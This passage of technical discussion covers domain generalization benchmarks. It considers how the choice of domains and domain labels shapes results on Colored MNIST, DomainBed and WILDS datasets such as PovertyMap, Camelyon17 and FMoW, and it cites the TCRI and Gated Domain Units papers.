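*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much results depend on the choice of domains. On Colored MNIST, the baseline methods did well on the two domains with the usual link between colour and label and poorly on the one where it was reversed. Adding another domain with the usual link left a large gap between performance on the worst domain and the typical one, but adding a second reversed domain narrowed it considerably, presumably because the models could learn in training that colour is unreliable.

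In Colored MNIST, the correlation between color and label is reversed in one domain, which gives a method like IRM room to improve on ERM. This is consistent with IRM's large lead over ERM on that dataset in DomainBed, though IRM had that lead only when models were selected using data from the test domain (oracle selection).

The explanation fits some WILDS datasets better than others. On PovertyMap, the ID and OOD scores in the WILDS 2.0 experiments have a correlation of about 0.93 across the methods, counting ERM with and without augmentation separately, so the OOD ranking adds little to the ID ranking. On Camelyon17, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both scored slightly above ERM at the training hospitals but 11 to 14 points below it at the test hospital, so this dataset separates models that perform similarly at the training hospitals. Its OOD scores can also reveal a better model, as SwAV's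 result shows.

There is also room for improvement. ERM did far better on FMoW when it had labels from the test period, which shows that the network and the images aren't what limits the score. It doesn't prove that a method without those labels could do as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked how to establish an upper bound on what is achievable in a new domain, and nobody has a general answer.

The domain labels may also be a poor guide to how the data vary. Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, point out that tissue slides vary because of patients, staining and scanners, and not necessarily because of the hospital. Two slides from one hospital may differ more than two from different hospitals. They also argue that OGB-MolPCBA has so many scaffolds, about 120,000, that it is hard to find anything that stays the same across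 all of them. Their method assumes that every domain is a mixture of the same few hidden distributions, learns a representation of each distribution, and weights its predictions by how closely a new example resembles them. They report consistent gains on image, text and graph data from WILDS.

If this account of the labels is right, CORAL's poor result on Camelyon17 may be due more to matching features by hospital than to feature matching in general. Running CORAL with groups based on stain or scanner, under the same tuning budget, would help to test this.
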